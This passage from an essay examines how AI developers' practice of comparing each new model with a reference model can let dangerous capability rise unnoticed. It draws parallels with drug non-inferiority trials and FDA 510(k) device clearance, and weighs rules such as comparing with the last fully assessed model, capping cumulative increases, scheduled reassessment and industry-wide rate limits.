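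Epoch's index measures general capability rather than danger, so a model could gain 3 points by getting better at mathematics while its knowledge of viruses stayed the same. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch recalculates them as it adds benchmarks, and its 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is wider than any of the 16 steps. A developer who approved every model that wasn't significantly better than the last could therefore have approved many of them. But the intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro are almost 29 points apart, so there is no doubt that the score rose overall.

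Open-weight models, which matter most for the availability argument, advanced in even smaller steps between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The best open-weight score rose from 139.7 to 152.0 over that period, but each new record beat the previous one by less than 3 points. Every developer that set a record could have said that its model added little to what people could already download, even though the total increase was more than 12 points. Comparing their models with closed ones would have let developers justify even larger increases. Epoch AI found that the best closed models have been 8 points ahead of the best open-weight ones on average since January 2026.

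### Drug trials

Medical researchers have worried about this problem for longer, because new drugs often reach patients through non-inferiority trials. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine-prevention drugs, explains why the decline can go unnoticed. A trial that compares drug B with drug A but has no placebo group doesn't test whether A still works.

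According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, guidance from American and European regulators typically calls for a margin that preserves at least half of the established drug's effect. Researchers should also decide how large a loss would be clinically acceptable, and use the narrower of the two limits. But losses can still add up when each new drug is compared with the one before it. If drug A prevents four more migraine days a month than a placebo, then under the first rule alone, B could prevent as few as two, C one and D half a day.

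*A victim of its own progress* recommends tying the margin at least partly to the comparator's original placebo-controlled results. A stricter version would require every later drug to keep half of A's benefit. Drug C would then fail, because it prevents one migraine day and the minimum is two.

Badly run trials make a decline more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients end up taking the other group's treatment, the two groups' results become more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. In the article's example, the drug accepted after a chain of four trials could be 40% less effective than the original.

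Tests of AI models can have the same flaw. Suppose a faulty tool makes both models fail 30% of the tasks, whatever their ability. A real gap of 6 points then shrinks to about 4, and the new model appears to be within a 5-point margin. As *Through the looking glass* points out, a non-inferiority trial has no internal check that it could have detected a difference. Drug researchers can sometimes add a placebo group as a check. An AI developer could include a third model that it knows to be more capable than the reference model. If the test can't distinguish those two, it can't show that the new model is within the margin either.

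It is less clear whether efficacy really declines over a series of trials. *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated successive trials under various assumptions about how good the new drugs are, which drug serves as the comparator and how researchers analyse the results. It found that bio-creep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next, which breaks what statisticians call the constancy assumption. For example, an antibiotic that worked well against a placebo 20 years ago may work poorly now because bacteria have become resistant. A new drug that is nearly as good as the antibiotic is today could then be almost useless.

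This is consistent with the concern about wide margins. The margins determine how much decline the trials permit, but the decline happens only if enough of the new drugs are actually worse.

### Medical devices

The closest parallel to a chain of AI releases is the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices that it reviews before sale. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer must show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

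Manufacturers often meet this standard with laboratory tests and no clinical trial. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device, and so on back to devices sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress introduced the modern system of device regulation. Those early devices could serve as predicates although the FDA had never assessed them. The EU Code of Practice similarly allows AI models released before July 2025 to serve as the basis for comparison.

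The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, found in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that 510(k) clearance generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't do so as long as the standard is equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended that the FDA replace the pathway with a new system covering devices before and after they go on sale. It did not claim that the devices already on the market were unsafe.

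*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, did not have to run a clinical trial before selling the ASR XL, an artificial hip. It recalled the device in 2010, after registry data from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. The ancestry of the ASR XL went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, some of them metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had since abandoned.

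The ancestry was so large partly because a device can have several predicates, for example one for the cup and another for the head of the joint. AI developers also cite different reference models for different abilities, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5. Using several reference models can hide an increase in capability even if every comparison is correct. A new model could match one existing model at the first step of an attack and another at the second, yet be far more likely than either to complete the whole attack.

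*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) covers 156 devices that came through the 510(k) pathway and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for devices that could cause serious injury or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had at least one predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 had a descendant that also had a Class I recall.

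The team started from devices that had already gone wrong, so the 44% doesn't measure how much risk a recalled predicate adds. To estimate that risk, the team compared descendants of recalled predicates with descendants of similar predicates that had not been recalled. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Inherited flaws could explain this, but so could differences between the groups that matching didn't remove, such as some kinds of device being riskier than others. The finding is still a good reason to check what happened to a reference before accepting it.

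The pathway has a reasonable defence. Manufacturers improve devices in small steps, and a clinical trial for every new catheter tip would be expensive and delay useful changes. Doctors' years of successful use of a predicate provide evidence about a device that closely resembles it. FDA reviewers can also ask for clinical data when the differences matter. The agency clears roughly 3,000 devices a year this way, so 156 devices with serious recalls over five years is a small share.

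The FDA kept the pathway but changed parts of it:

- In 2016 it required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to apply for full approval, with evidence that the devices are safe and effective.
- In 2019 it began to let manufacturers of some well-understood devices show that they meet performance criteria set by the FDA, instead of comparing performance directly with a predicate's.
- In 2023 it published draft advice on choosing predicates, which recommends avoiding those with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

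In 2018 the FDA also considered steering manufacturers towards predicates less than ten years old. Recent predicates usually reflect better engineering, but requiring them makes chains of comparisons longer, because each device can serve as a predicate for only a limited time. Fixed performance criteria avoid this problem, but writing them requires knowing what a safe device can do.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

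The most important difference is that a drug company wants its drug to work, so most of its effort helps prevent a decline in efficacy, while an AI company wants its model to be more capable. Small increases in capability are therefore the normal result of the AI company's work, and many of the abilities it wants are also useful to attackers. Epoch's record rose by 35.5 points, but the changes would have largely cancelled out if new models had been weaker than their predecessors as often as they were stronger.

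That makes the simulations by Everson-Stewart and Emerson less reassuring for AI than for drugs. The exception they found is also likely to apply, because a reference model's capabilities change after it is assessed, as people find better prompts and tools.

Medical regulators usually find out about failures eventually, because surgeons see patients whose hip implants have failed and registries record the cases. An AI developer is trying to prevent events that have never happened, so its models could become much more capable than the one it first compared against before any evidence of harm appears. One person with a sufficiently dangerous model could also harm a great many people who never used it, whereas a bad implant harms the patients who receive it.

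A new artificial hip or drug also usually replaces another in a given patient, whereas attackers can use a new AI model together with all the earlier ones. But AI developers have the advantage that they can keep an old model and run it again alongside the new one as often as they like, while nobody can repeat a trial from 1995 with the same patients.

### What would limit the drift

Epoch's 16 records allow a rough comparison of possible rules. The table assumes that a single developer released all the models and had fully assessed GPT-4, and that a new model needs a full assessment if it exceeds its reference by more than 3 points. The last column gives the largest gap between a model that passed without a full assessment and the most recent model that had one.

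| Rule | Full assessments | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous record-holder | 3 | 15.9 points |
| The same, with a full assessment if more than six months have passed since the last one | 6 | 6.2 points |
| Compare with the last fully assessed model | 8 | 2.9 points |
| Always compare with GPT-4 | 13 | 2.6 points |

#### Comparing with a fully assessed model

Comparing every new model with the first one assessed limits the total increase to a single margin, but the comparison soon stops being useful. By June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than 3 points above GPT-4, so every later record-holder would have needed a full assessment.

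Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one is the better trade-off. It would have required eight full assessments in about three years, five more than the rule that let the increases add up, but no model more than 3 points above a fully assessed one would have passed without a full assessment itself. This works only if assessors judge whether the model's absolute risk is acceptable. If they judge only how much riskier it is than the last model, they set a new baseline without checking whether the total risk is acceptable.

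The developer also has to keep the assessed model in working order and run it on current tests with current tools. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* suggests a way to make this comparison more reliable. Researchers who want to shorten a course of treatment can test successively shorter courses, each against the last one they accepted, but this risks a gradual loss of effect. The design avoids this by testing all the durations in a single trial. An AI developer could likewise run the assessed model and all its successors together on the same tasks.

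Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule, which it dropped in February 2026, worked this way. The EU Code also works this way for reference models released since July 2025, unless a model that used the Code's exemptions can itself become a reference.

None of this helps with the availability argument, because that argument doesn't require the reference model to have passed any assessment. A developer who relies on it can limit the drift by also reporting the increase over a fixed baseline, such as the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

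#### Capping the total increase

A developer could continue to compare each model with its predecessor, keep a running total of the measured increases, and do a full assessment when the total reaches a cap. This takes little extra testing because it reuses results the developer already has, but the errors accumulate along with the increases. In a comparison with 1,190 tasks per model, the standard error is about 2 points. Over ten such comparisons, each on fresh tasks, the standard error of the total is √10 × 2, or about 6.3 points, and the upper bound is about 10 points above the measured total. Testing the tenth model directly against the original would reduce that margin to about 3 points.

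The cap also has to apply to each dangerous skill separately, and it can't be the same number for every attack, as the five-step example shows.

Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's "High" level already act as a kind of cap. A developer can't truthfully say that a model above the threshold is below it, however many small steps led there. But this protects people only if the developer tests each model directly against the threshold. If it infers that a model is below "High" because the previous model was, the threshold no longer limits how much capabilities can increase over successive releases.

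#### Reassessing on a schedule

Developers can easily get round a rule that requires a full assessment every few releases by combining several improvements in one release or changing a model without giving it a new name. The rule also gives equal weight to GPT-5 Pro, which exceeded GPT-5 by 0.3 points on Epoch's index, and o1, which exceeded the previous record by 6.0 points.

A time limit is harder to avoid, since it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a release or an increase. It still allows whatever progress happens in the interval. The record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month interval allows a rise of about 7 points. The main drawback is that testing takes up experts' time, even when a model has hardly changed. A deadline can also lead to rushed testing.

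Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and the EU Code's six-monthly updates to Model Reports both follow such a schedule, although the Code exempts models that count as similarly safe or safer for every risk. A developer could combine the two approaches by comparing each model with the last fully assessed one and reassessing after six months in any case. This would cover both sudden jumps and slow drift.

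#### Limiting the rate across the industry

All these rules apply to one developer at a time, so companies that each stay within their own margin can still raise the total much faster than any one of them could alone. Only a limit on the whole industry would address this directly.

Dividing such a limit among companies would be impractical. If the industry could add 5 points a year and each of five companies received 1 point, a company would need to test each model on about 30,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally capable model was within its share. It would make more sense for one body to track the most capable models as a group and require stronger safeguards, or a pause in releases, when the group advances too quickly.

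That body would need access to unreleased models and the power to stop a company whose own tests look fine. The limit would delay useful abilities along with dangerous ones, and companies it didn't cover could carry on as before. Williams and colleagues quote clauses from six companies' frameworks, none of which sets a limit of this kind. They think a gradual, unnoticed rise in risk is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

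The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice of baseline as an open question and says companies would benefit from common practices. Companies could start by measuring each new model against the same fixed set of older models and publishing the results. This wouldn't by itself limit the total increase, but it would let outsiders calculate it, which they can't do when each company reports only the difference from its own last release.
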